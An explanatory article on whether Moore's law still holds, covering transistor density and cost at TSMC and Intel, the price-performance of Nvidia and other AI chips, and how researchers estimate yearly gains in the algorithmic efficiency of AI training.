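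The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's Law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because the added transistors would have melted the chip. This is plausible for the decades when clock rates were also rising. But transistor counts kept growing after Dennard scaling ended, because designers held clock rates down and left parts of the chip idle at any given moment.

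Gains in energy efficiency slowed too. In 2010 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey reported that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years, or 19 months, since the 1950s, a trend now called Koomey's law. Ideal Dennard scaling would have doubled it every 16 months, because energy per switch falls by κ³. Dennard scaling can explain only part of the trend, though, since the early machines ran on vacuum tubes. In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data and found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. At that rate, efficiency would rise about 14-fold in ten years, compared with about 83-fold at the old rate.

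### From bigger chips to cheaper transistors

Chipmakers changed what they meant by progress. Mack, in IEEE Spectrum, distinguishes successive versions of the law by manufacturers' goals. Manufacturers first scaled up, putting more components on each chip to replace separate parts, which he calls Moore's Law 1.0. They then scaled down, making each transistor smaller and cheaper even when the number per chip did not grow, which he calls Moore's Law 2.0. The names of manufacturing generations reflect this shift, as the industry based them on the capacity of memory chips in the 1980s and on the size of the features on the chip from the early 1990s.

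Scaling down connects the law to price through a simple relation:

cost per transistor = cost per unit of chip area ÷ transistors per unit of chip area

The cost per transistor falls as fast as density rises only if the cost of silicon per unit of area stays constant, as it did for decades. In his 2006 retrospective, Moore compared chipmaking to selling real estate at about a billion dollars an acre. Manufacturers kept the price steady by wasting fewer chips, using larger wafers and buying faster equipment. According to Mack, the machines that print patterns on wafers cost 100 times as much in 2015 as they had 35 years earlier, but they worked 100 times as fast.

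In the decade before 2015, however, the cost of a transistor no longer fell as fast as its area. The area per transistor shrank about 25% a year, but the cost per unit of area rose about 10% a year, so the cost of a transistor fell by 1 − 1.10 × 0.75, or about 17.5% a year. At that rate, it halved every 43 months. If the cost per unit of area had stayed constant, it would have halved every 29 months.

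Mack expected a Moore's Law 3.0, in which manufacturers would combine different functions on one chip, as in a phone camera that joins an image sensor to a processor. He acknowledged that this offers no regular, predictable road map. Without a regular rate, the new version seems to share only its name with the old ones.

### Back before the transistor

Halfhill complained in 2004 that people were applying the law to disk capacity, network bandwidth, digital camera resolution and even the business fortunes of Netscape, a software company. Moore had made a similar observation, which Tuomi quotes: "Moore's Law has been the name given to everything that changes exponentially." At the 2005 event, an audience member asked him about futurists who extended the law to genetics, robotics and nanotechnology. Moore said he was happy to take credit for all of it. Asked whether the extension was valid,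 he said he couldn't comment because he hadn't made the plots.

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy, using machines from throughout the twentieth century. The earliest were mechanical calculators, and later ones used relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally chips. The points rise through all five technologies, so he called Moore's Law the fifth paradigm of a longer trend. He estimated that the doubling time also shortened, from about three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and about one year by the time he wrote.

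Kurzweil's curve is a separate claim about the price of computation. It is not inferred from component counts, since chips did not exist for most of its first sixty years, and it could hold even if transistors stopped shrinking. But Kurzweil chose which machines to plot, as Moore chose the chips on his 1975 graph, and a doubling time that keeps getting shorter is a different pattern from Moore's regular one. Extending the curve into the future also requires assuming that another technology will be ready when chips reach their limits. On Kurzweil's count, a new technology has taken over in this way four times, which is a small sample, and nothing in the physics of chips makes a fifth time likely.

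## Are transistor density and AI chips still improving at Moore's rate?

Logic density at TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, slightly less than doubled between 2020 and 2025. Doubling every two years would have increased it 5.7-fold. But the largest AI chip packages of 2024 had about as many transistors as doubling every two years since 1971 would give, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has kept growing at close to that rate.

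### Measuring density

Dividing a chip's transistor count by its area gives its average density, but that depends on the mix of circuits on the chip as well as on the manufacturing process. To compare processes, engineers use standard cells, the small ready-made blocks from which designers assemble logic. Mark Bohr of Intel proposed a common formula in 2017:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a flip-flop ÷ its area)

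A NAND gate is a simple logic gate with four transistors, and a flip-flop is a larger block that stores one bit. If the gate takes up 0.02 square micrometres and a 32-transistor flip-flop takes up 0.1, their densities are 200 million and 320 million transistors per square millimetre. The weighted average, 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 320, gives a combined density of 248 million. Chipmakers usually quote this figure for their smallest cells. Fast chips use larger cells, so their real density is lower.

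Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) explains that TSMC also quotes a "chip density" for an imaginary chip that is 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits. These parts shrink at different rates, and the ones that shrink least limit the density gain for the whole chip. Going from TSMC's 5 nm process (N5) to the main version of its 3 nm process (N3E) made logic about 1.6 times as dense, while the memory cells stayed the same size. If the analog circuits did not shrink either, the chip would need 0.5 ÷ 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.81 of its old area, making it only 1.23 times as dense.

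The "nm" in process names no longer refers to a physical length. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, went from a 28 nm process in 2012 to a 4 nm one in 2024. If all lengths had shrunk sevenfold, density would have risen 49-fold. In a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, called the node numbers "a little bit made up" and said the spacing of the metal wires had shrunk by a little less than a factor of three. A threefold shrink in both directions would make a chip nine times as dense.

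### The newest processes

TSMC's own figures show the steps getting smaller. The names that start with A count in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre.

| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Stated gain in density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | N16 | 3× (logic) |
| N3E | 2023 | N5 | 1.6× (logic) |
| N2P | 2026 | N3E | 1.2× (logic), 1.15× (chip) |
| A16 | 2027 | N2P | 1.07–1.10× (chip) |
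| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 1.23× (logic), 1.2× (chip) |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 1.06× (logic) |

N2, which has the same design rules as N2P, went into volume production in 2025, five years after N5. Over those five years, logic density rose by a factor of 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92, or one doubling in a little over five years. A gain of 1.23 times in the three years from N2 to A14 would be slower still, at one doubling in ten years.

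Customers get more than density from a new process. TSMC says N2P uses 36% less power than N3E at the same speed. A16 moves the power wires to the back of the silicon, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front.

Intel says its 18A process, which went into volume production in 2025, has up to 30% higher chip density than its predecessor, Intel 3. But SemiWiki ranked TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, well ahead of Intel's and Samsung's in high-density logic, with Intel second. SemiWiki had to estimate Intel's dimensions. The research firm TechInsights put TSMC's process at about 313 million transistors per square millimetre, Intel's at about 238 million and Samsung's at about 231 million.

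### Memory cells that stopped shrinking

A processor's cache is made of SRAM (static random-access memory), which usually takes six transistors per bit. An SRAM cell covered 0.021 square micrometres in N5, TSMC's 5 nm process, and James reported in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that it was no smaller in N3E, a 3 nm process. Designers who moved a chip to 3 nm therefore got denser logic but hardly any more room for cache.

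SRAM partly resumed shrinking at 2 nm. Lammers gives a density of 38.1 million bits per square millimetre for TSMC's N2 process, against 32 million for the N5 generation, a gain of 19% in five years. Sources disagree about how TSMC achieved this gain. Before TSMC presented the process, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported a smaller memory cell of about 0.0175 square micrometres. Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* describes a later, more detailed presentation, in which the cell was still 0.021 square micrometres and TSMC had shrunk the surrounding circuits used to read and write the cells.

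If Lapedus is right, the cells now cover about four-fifths of the memory's area, up from about two-thirds. Moore called this kind of gain cleverness in 1975, and it has the same limit, since removing all the remaining overhead would increase density by only another quarter.

### Transistors per chip and per package

Companies can still put more transistors on a product by using more silicon. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey 2026), published in October, charts transistors per chip from 1975 to 2025 for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. The data come from a database that Koomey and colleagues at MIT built and planned to release in November. The average for each year (a geometric mean) has fallen behind a two-year doubling, and Koomey concludes that Moore's Law is "definitely slowing".

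Our World in Data, by contrast, argues that the law accurately predicted transistor counts over the past 50 years. Sources can disagree in this way because they count different chips. Koomey's average includes ordinary processors, whereas Moore's 1975 graph showed some of the most complex chips on the market. If buyers choose smaller processors, the average falls behind Moore's rate even when the most complex chips keep up with it.

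Whether transistor counts have kept pace with Moore's Law depends on what counts as a chip. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,250 transistors in 1971, so doubling every two years would give about 214 billion in 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell, released that year, has about 208 billion, but they are split between two pieces of silicon, or dies, joined in one package. The table compares the possible answers.

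| What one counts in 2024 | Transistors | Compared with 214 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One Blackwell die | 104 billion | about two years behind |
| The Blackwell package | 208 billion | on schedule |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 4 trillion | about eight years ahead |

PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025) lists the WSE-3, a single processor made from a whole silicon wafer, separately from ordinary chips. Its transistor count is ahead of Moore's Law because the processor is enormous, not because its transistors are unusually small.

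Nvidia joined two dies in Blackwell because its single dies were already close to the largest area that the machines that print patterns on wafers can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. Dally joked in his lecture that with Blackwell "we kind of cheated a little bit". Larger chips accounted for over four of the sixteen doublings that Moore counted in 1975, but a single die now has little room left to grow.

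Separate dies also waste less silicon. Suppose fatal flaws fall at random, with an average of one per 1,000 square millimetres. A die of 1,600 square millimetres, if it could be printed, would work e^(−1.6) = 20% of the time, and a die of 800 would work e^(−0.8) = 45% of the time. A manufacturer that tests the small dies before joining them can therefore use more than twice as much of its silicon. Spare cores also reduce waste. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, note that the chip in Nvidia's H100 has 18,432 basic processing cores, but Nvidia sells it with at most 16,896 switched on, so it can still sell a chip with a few faulty cores.

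The two dies in Blackwell exchange 10 terabytes a second, and programs can treat them as one GPU. Joining them is an engineering achievement, but it doesn't make each transistor cheaper, because a package with two dies needs twice the silicon.

### Transistors per dollar

Chip density rises 15% from N3E to N2P, so transistors get cheaper only if the price of a wafer rises by less than 15%. TSMC does not publish its prices, but press reports have put a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000 and a 3 nm one at about $20,000. At those prices, a transistor would cost 1.5 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.3 times as much at 2 nm as at 3 nm. This ratio may fall as TSMC produces fewer defective chips.

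The stall in transistor cost probably started much earlier. At a chip conference in December 2023, Milind Shah of Google showed that the cost of 100 million logic gates had been roughly flat since the 28 nm generation of the early 2010s. Chris Mack's estimate that transistors got 17.5% cheaper each year covers the decade before 2015, much of which came before the stall.

This matters more than the slower growth in density for Moore's original argument, which was about the cost per component. Customers who pay more per transistor are buying speed and lower power use, which AI companies will often pay for. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC now plans separate processes for AI and other heavy computing, where cost matters less than for phones.

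### What a dollar of AI chips buys

The performance per dollar of AI chips has improved much faster than the cost of transistors. Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 and divided it by what buyers spent on them. After inflation, performance per dollar grew about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still listed this figure in November 2026.

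Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An 8-bit operation therefore counts half as much as a 16-bit one, and a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long shows no gain by this measure.

Price-performance rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips replaced the H100 generation. The estimated growth therefore comes mostly from one change of generation, and another three-year period could look quite different. The estimate also uses roughly what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturers as the price of their chips, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. This overstates the price-performance of Google's and Amazon's chips relative to Nvidia's.

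Longer records give somewhat slower growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Top speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, but launch prices rose about 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew 41% a year, doubling about every two years. In 32-bit arithmetic, speed per dollar grew 31% a year, doubling about every 2.6 years. They could not find prices for about a third of the GPUs and did not adjust for inflation, which makes the gains per dollar look smaller. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning. By these estimates, the price version of Moore's Law is roughly holding for AI chips.

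Cheaper transistors explain little of this. Nvidia's P100 had 15.3 billion transistors in 2016, and the GB300 of 2025 has about 208 billion, or 13.6 times as many, at 5.5 times the price after inflation. A dollar therefore buys about 2.5 times as many transistors, whereas doubling every two years for nine years would have given about 23 times as many. With about 200 times the P100's performance, the GB300 gets about 15 times as much work out of each transistor. The two factors multiply to the roughly 37-fold gain per dollar that Epoch AI reports:

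2.5 (transistors per dollar) × 15 (speed per transistor) ≈ 37

Measured in doublings, about a quarter of the gain came from more transistors per dollar. Nvidia's price also covers memory, packaging and profit, so if its profit margin has grown, the 2.5 figure understates any fall in manufacturing cost.

### Huang's law

At a 2018 Nvidia conference, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described "a new law" of computing. He said Moore's Law had given a tenfold gain every five years, while Nvidia's GPUs had sped up simulations of molecules 25-fold in the last five. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes the speech and traces the name "Huang's Law" to IEEE Spectrum's report on it. Huang's tenfold figure assumes a doubling every 18 months. Doubling every two years would have given only a 5.7-fold gain, making Nvidia's speedup look more impressive by comparison.

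Nvidia later applied the idea to AI. At a trade show in 2024 it presented a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from the P100's 19 trillion operations a second to 20,000 trillion for Blackwell's B200. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that half of them are zeros the chip can skip. Each halving of the number length roughly doubles a chip's speed, so at 16 bits and without skipping zeros the B200 does about 2,500 trillion operations a second. That is about a 130-fold gain, which is still a doubling about every 14 months. The B200 has two dies, so the gain per die is about 65-fold.

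Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law mainly as a forecast. It mixes performance figures from different number formats, and they calculate that it implies growth of 138% a year, about twice the rate they found. Formats cannot keep getting shorter, so a trend that mixes them cannot continue.

### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Dally's slides *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) break down the gain in performance per Nvidia chip over about ten years, from the 2012 K20X, at 3.94 trillion operations a second, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion. He added Blackwell in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) and gave the updated figures again in his 2026 lecture.

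| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to Blackwell | Doublings to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× | 5.0 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | 1.6 |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 1.0 |
| Second die | – | 2× | 1.0 |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× | 12.2 |

The biggest factor, 16, comes from using shorter numbers. Multiplying two numbers means combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, so a 32-bit multiplication takes 1,024 small steps and an 8-bit one takes 64. According to Dally's slides, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit integer one uses 0.2, an 18-fold difference. He said in his lecture that going from 8 bits to 4 saved almost another factor of four. The table has only a factor of two, which matches Blackwell's top speeds of 10,000 trillion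 operations a second at 8 bits and 20,000 trillion at 4.

Complex instructions reduce the energy a chip spends on fetching and decoding instructions, because each one does more arithmetic. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes a GPU about 30 picojoules, while one multiplication and one addition take about 1.5. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, or grids of numbers, and adds the result to a third. It does 64 multiplications and 64 additions, which use 110 picojoules, with the same 30 picojoules of overhead. The energy for one multiplication and one addition falls from 31.5 picojoules to 2.2, a 14-fold gain, which is close to Dally's figure. This works because neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Nvidia calls its matrix multiplication circuits tensor cores.

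Sparsity means skipping calculations that involve zeros. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip half the work when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Developers have to arrange the network that way without spoiling its accuracy, so only some programs get the twofold gain. Dally counts both sparsity and shorter numbers as chip gains, although they also depend on changes to the algorithm.

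On Dally's figures, the manufacturing process contributed 1.6 of 12.2 doublings, or 13%. That understates the contribution of transistors, because Dally measured the process by performance per watt. His factor of 3 covers the energy saved by smaller transistors but not the extra transistors that Nvidia could fit on a chip. Blackwell has 29 times as many transistors as the K20X's 7.1 billion, an increase of 4.9 doublings. Tensor cores need many of those transistors. If all 4.9 doublings count toward the gain, transistors account for about 40% of it, and the other 60% comes from getting more operations out of each transistor.

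The breakdown is also rough because it doesn't list extra power as a separate factor. Dally's 2024 slides put the gain in speed at 5,000-fold and the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, so Blackwell must use about four times as much power as the K20X. Some of the listed factors must therefore include the effect of that extra power.

All these figures are also for top speed. On MLPerf, a standard set of tests of how long it takes to train real models, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 was in Nvidia's first results two and a half years earlier. Better software had already made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast, so the new chip added a factor of about 2.7, compared with a 3.2-fold increase in top speed on paper.

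### How much is left

Several of Dally's factors are close to their limits. The overhead of fetching and decoding instructions is down to about 11% in current GPUs, so removing it would gain very little. Numbers are now 4 bits long, so their length can be halved only twice more, and shorter numbers reduce accuracy. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that past growth will continue, because much of it came from such short-term solutions.

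The speed at which Nvidia's GPUs read from their main memory has doubled only about every 3.4 years. Per dollar, it has grown about 8% a year, doubling every nine years. A program that spends most of its time waiting for memory has therefore gained far less than the chips' peak computing speeds suggest.

Dally is more optimistic. In his 2024 slides, he forecasts another tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. That would sustain the pace of the last twelve years, when chip speed doubled about once a year, for a little over three years.

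## How is algorithmic efficiency in AI training measured, and how fast has it grown?

A chip's top speed is on its specification sheet, but researchers have to infer the gain due to better training methods by comparing models of different ages. One way is to choose a test score and find the least compute used to reach it in each year. The other is to fit a formula to the scores of many models and calculate how much compute the newer methods save.

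The best-known studies of both kinds appeared between 2020 and 2024 and cover models that are now old. Estimates of efficiency growth from 2025 and 2026 range from 1.6× to about 60× a year. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's Law, is about 1.4× a year.

### Retraining networks to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown took about 15 image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019, mostly from free code with its suggested settings, and trained them on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. One pass through all the images is called an epoch. For each network, they recorded how many epochs it needed to match AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy, and then calculated:

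training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs needed

AlexNet trained for 90 epochs at 0.77 billion FLOP per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion FLOP per image to match AlexNet's accuracy. Both FLOP figures leave out the work of correcting the weights, but including it would roughly triple both and leave the ratio unchanged. Each epoch covers the same number of images, so the newer network needed (90 ÷ 4) × (0.77 ÷ 0.39) ≈ 44 times less compute. Over the seven years between the two networks, the compute required halved about every 16 months.

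A network can save computation in training by learning from fewer passes through the data or by doing less arithmetic on each pass. The two brackets separate these savings, and the table gives both for each network that set a new record.

| Network | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving in FLOP per epoch | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
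| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many FLOP per epoch as AlexNet but needed less compute overall because it trained in far fewer epochs. ShuffleNet saved more by using less compute per image. Hernandez and Brown did not measure how much each invention contributed, but they credited several, including sparser connections, which reduce the arithmetic a network does. Another was batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers and had cut the compute needed to match another network, Inception, 14-fold. Some of the gain came from choosing the right network size. When they shrank a larger network, ResNet-50, to suit AlexNet's lower accuracy target, it needed 2.1 times less compute.

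### How firm is the 44×?

AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training epochs. If training had stopped there, the target would have been slightly lower, AlexNet would have used much less compute, and Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30× instead of 44×. The doubling time would have changed less, because a gain of 30× over seven years means one doubling about every 17 months, less than two months longer than with 44×.

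The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, made a bigger difference. The standard settings cut it sharply after 30 epochs, and many networks matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, the measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold. They did this for every network they trained except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule. That choice is defensible because a better schedule is itself an improvement in method, but the size of the measured gain depends partly on how carefully someone tunes the newer networks.

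Hernandez and Brown thought 44× was more likely too low than too high, because only AlexNet had been tuned for AlexNet's level of accuracy. Their count also starts with AlexNet, the first network to reach that accuracy, so it leaves out any compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods, which might have needed vastly more.

By the same method, the training compute needed to match ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9% fell 10-fold in about four years, halving every 17 months. For English-to-French translation, it fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. Compute also fell 8-fold in one year for the board game Go and 5-fold in two months for the video game Dota 2, but those savings came from single research groups improving their own systems, so they are weak evidence of the pace of a whole field.

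### Why the 44× and Moore's 11× multiply

Hernandez and Brown compared their 44× with the 11× that Moore's Law would give over the same seven years, assuming a doubling every two years (2^(7÷2) ≈ 11). The 44× is a saving in the number of FLOP, while the 11× is a saving in the cost of each FLOP, so the 11× is not a share of the 44× that came from better chips.

Suppose training AlexNet cost $1,000 in 2012. It would cost about $91 with 2019 chips and the 2012 method ($1,000 ÷ 11), about $23 with 2012 chips and the 2019 method ($1,000 ÷ 44), and about $2 with both 2019 chips and the 2019 method ($1,000 ÷ (44 × 11)). The total cost would fall by a factor of about 480, or about nine halvings, of which about five and a half come from better methods and about three and a half from better chips.

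The 11× figure assumes a two-year doubling and is not based on measured chip prices. Training costs in dollars can fall much faster than either trend. In the DAWNBench contest, the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Part of that 184-fold saving came from cheaper cloud computing and software that made fuller use of the chips, neither of which reduces the number of FLOP.

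### Does the choice of score matter?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the fixed-score method's results depend on the chosen benchmark and score. An old method can reach an easy score with modest extra compute, so the new method seems to save little. When the score is hard, the old method may need an enormous amount of compute or never reach it, which makes the new method seem to save almost all of the compute.

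A formula fitted to about a hundred image models predicts how quickly compute requirements fall for a given accuracy. The accuracy measure is stricter than Hernandez and Brown's because the model's first guess has to be right. AlexNet scores about 63% on this measure.

| Accuracy to reach | Halving time | Equivalent saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
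| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

Erdil and Besiroglu describe the spread as a factor of ten, which is true of the halving times. The difference in savings per year is far larger, and the figure in the last row is plainly not useful. But 88% was about the best any model could do at the time, and the halving time changes by only a month between 60% and 80%. Hernandez and Brown's two image scores also gave nearly the same halving time, 16 and 17 months. So the objection is strongest for scores near the frontier, which old methods could hardly reach.

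The choice of method mattered more for ordinary scores. At about AlexNet's accuracy, the fitted formula gives a halving time of under eight months, less than half the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found by retraining. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest this is partly because retrained old networks benefit from modern software, which makes the old methods look better than they were. They estimated that the overall halving time for image models was nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The interval includes both Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and Moore's 24.

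### Fitting a scaling law to language models

Fitting a scaling law became the standard way to measure algorithmic efficiency in language models with the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's errors fall as the model and its training data grow. A language model's error is its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text.

Ho and colleagues collected the scores of more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, from about 200 papers and from 25 models that they tested themselves. For 231 models, published from 2012 to 2023, they knew everything the formula needs: the score, the date, the number of weights (N) and the number of tokens of training data (D). To keep a few papers from dominating, they used at most three models from each. They started from this scaling law:

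loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The first term is the error from the model being too small, and the second is the error from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants to estimate. The original law also has a term for error that no model can remove, but the data were too noisy to estimate that term.

They then let better methods act like extra weights and extra data:

effective N = N × e^(a × years)

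effective D = D × e^(b × years)

With a and b in the formula, a 2023 model can have a lower loss than a 2019 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data. A computer finds the values of all the constants that best fit the 231 scores, and a and b then give the yearly gain from better methods.

The best fit had a ≈ 0.06 and b ≈ 0.9, so each year better methods made a model behave as though it had e^0.06 ≈ 1.06 times as many weights and e^0.9 ≈ 2.5 times as much data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply to about 2.6× a year, halving the compute needed every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit many times on random resamples of the data and reported a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That median is equivalent to a gain of 2.7× a year, and the interval to a range of 1.8× to 6.3×.

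The formula can also estimate the value of one invention. Ho and colleagues estimated that older designs would need about 7 times as much compute (95% confidence interval: 3 to 46) to match the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Counted in doublings, this compute-equivalent gain is about a fifth of the nine-year gain they inferred.

### Why the interval is so wide

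In the fitted formula, loss falls roughly as compute^(−1/20), so doubling the compute lowers it by only about 3.4%. Differences in how two papers prepared the test text can shift the loss by a few per cent, which can look like a factor of two in algorithmic efficiency.

Newer models also tend to be larger, so it is hard to tell whether a model is better because of its methods or its size. There is little data from before 2017, and many papers don't report the number of weights. The fit also doesn't clearly separate better use of weights (a) from better use of data (b). A higher estimate of one comes with a lower estimate of the other, and neither is reliably different from zero. Their combined effect is better established, but b could still reflect either methods that learn more from the same text or simply better text.

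To check the result, Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best together gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an even wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. They also tried the fixed-score method on language models, and found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 6 months, Gopher every 7, and Megatron-LM every 15. These checks favour a central rate of roughly 3× a year, but they use much the same data and so share its faults.

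The rate also implies that methods improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. Measuring such a gain directly would have required training a model with 2014 methods on a modern amount of compute.

Anson Ho, the study's lead author, has since become more doubtful about it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he uses updated data to give a new confidence interval of 1.5× to 64× a year around the same central estimate. He also accepts the economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that the formula assumes every lab has equally good methods at any given time. Because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate, or it could be faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2–6× a year from a 2024 study, which matches the original interval.

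### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies measure a wider range of skills than predicting text. Leading models soon reach nearly full marks on any one benchmark, so no single test covers many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. Scores from models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones, as students who sit two exams make it possible to compare the exams.

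They then used families of Meta's open Llama models to estimate how much compute alone raises a model's position on the scale. Models in a family share the same methods but differ in size, so the effect of size can be separated from that of methods. They attributed any improvement at the frontier that compute could not explain to better methods and data. They estimated an efficiency gain of about 6× a year, with a plausible range of 1× to 50×. The Llama and Llama 2 families gave estimates of 5× and 4×, while Llama 3.1 gave 20×, and the researchers did not know why it was so much higher.

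One attempt at a fixed-score estimate gave a median of about 10× a year, with a range of 2× to 400×. The estimate used so few models that the timing of a single release can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year.

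Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a software task a model can complete half the time, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. They compared models within families to separate the effect of compute from that of methods, and estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5× a year.

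The fastest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it tracks the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The weighted average of the resulting trends was about 60× a year, equivalent to halving the compute needed every two months, though the author chose the weights by judgement.

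At the other end of the range, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports efficiency growth of about 1.6× a year with data and model size held constant. Holding these constant excludes two of the main ways developers have improved training, so the estimate is closer to a measure of better algorithms alone.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pooled four estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth on fixed tasks and got about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Three of the estimates concern training, but the main one concerns inference, the running of a finished model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) is an example of how inference efficiency can be estimated from prices. It found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Limiting the comparison to open models, to reduce the effect of competition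 on prices, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices left a gain of about 3× a year. Training and inference need not improve at the same rate, so the pooled figure is only a rough guide to training.

| Estimate | What it compares | Saving per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Methods, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Tadepalli | Four fixed-task estimates, one of them for inference | 2.5× | 9 months |
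| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 5 months |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level of capability | 60× | 2 months |

### Why the new estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the estimates define better methods. Most include better training data. Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected text and text written by other models, and Epoch AI's Ho thinks most of the measured gain may come from data. He therefore prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress".

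Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, causes a more serious problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks like a 30-fold gain in efficiency, even though the teacher had to be trained first. This probably inflates estimates like MIRI's, because a model that catches up with others can be trained on their outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out the models they knew to be distilled, but labs don't always disclose distillation.

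Developers may also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use. Ho doubts that this changes the numbers much.

One direct comparison supports the slower estimates. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Based on how MMLU scores rise with compute across the GPT models, Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency grew 2–5× a year. This is only one pair of models, but the five-year gap is long enough that the exact release dates hardly affect the estimate.

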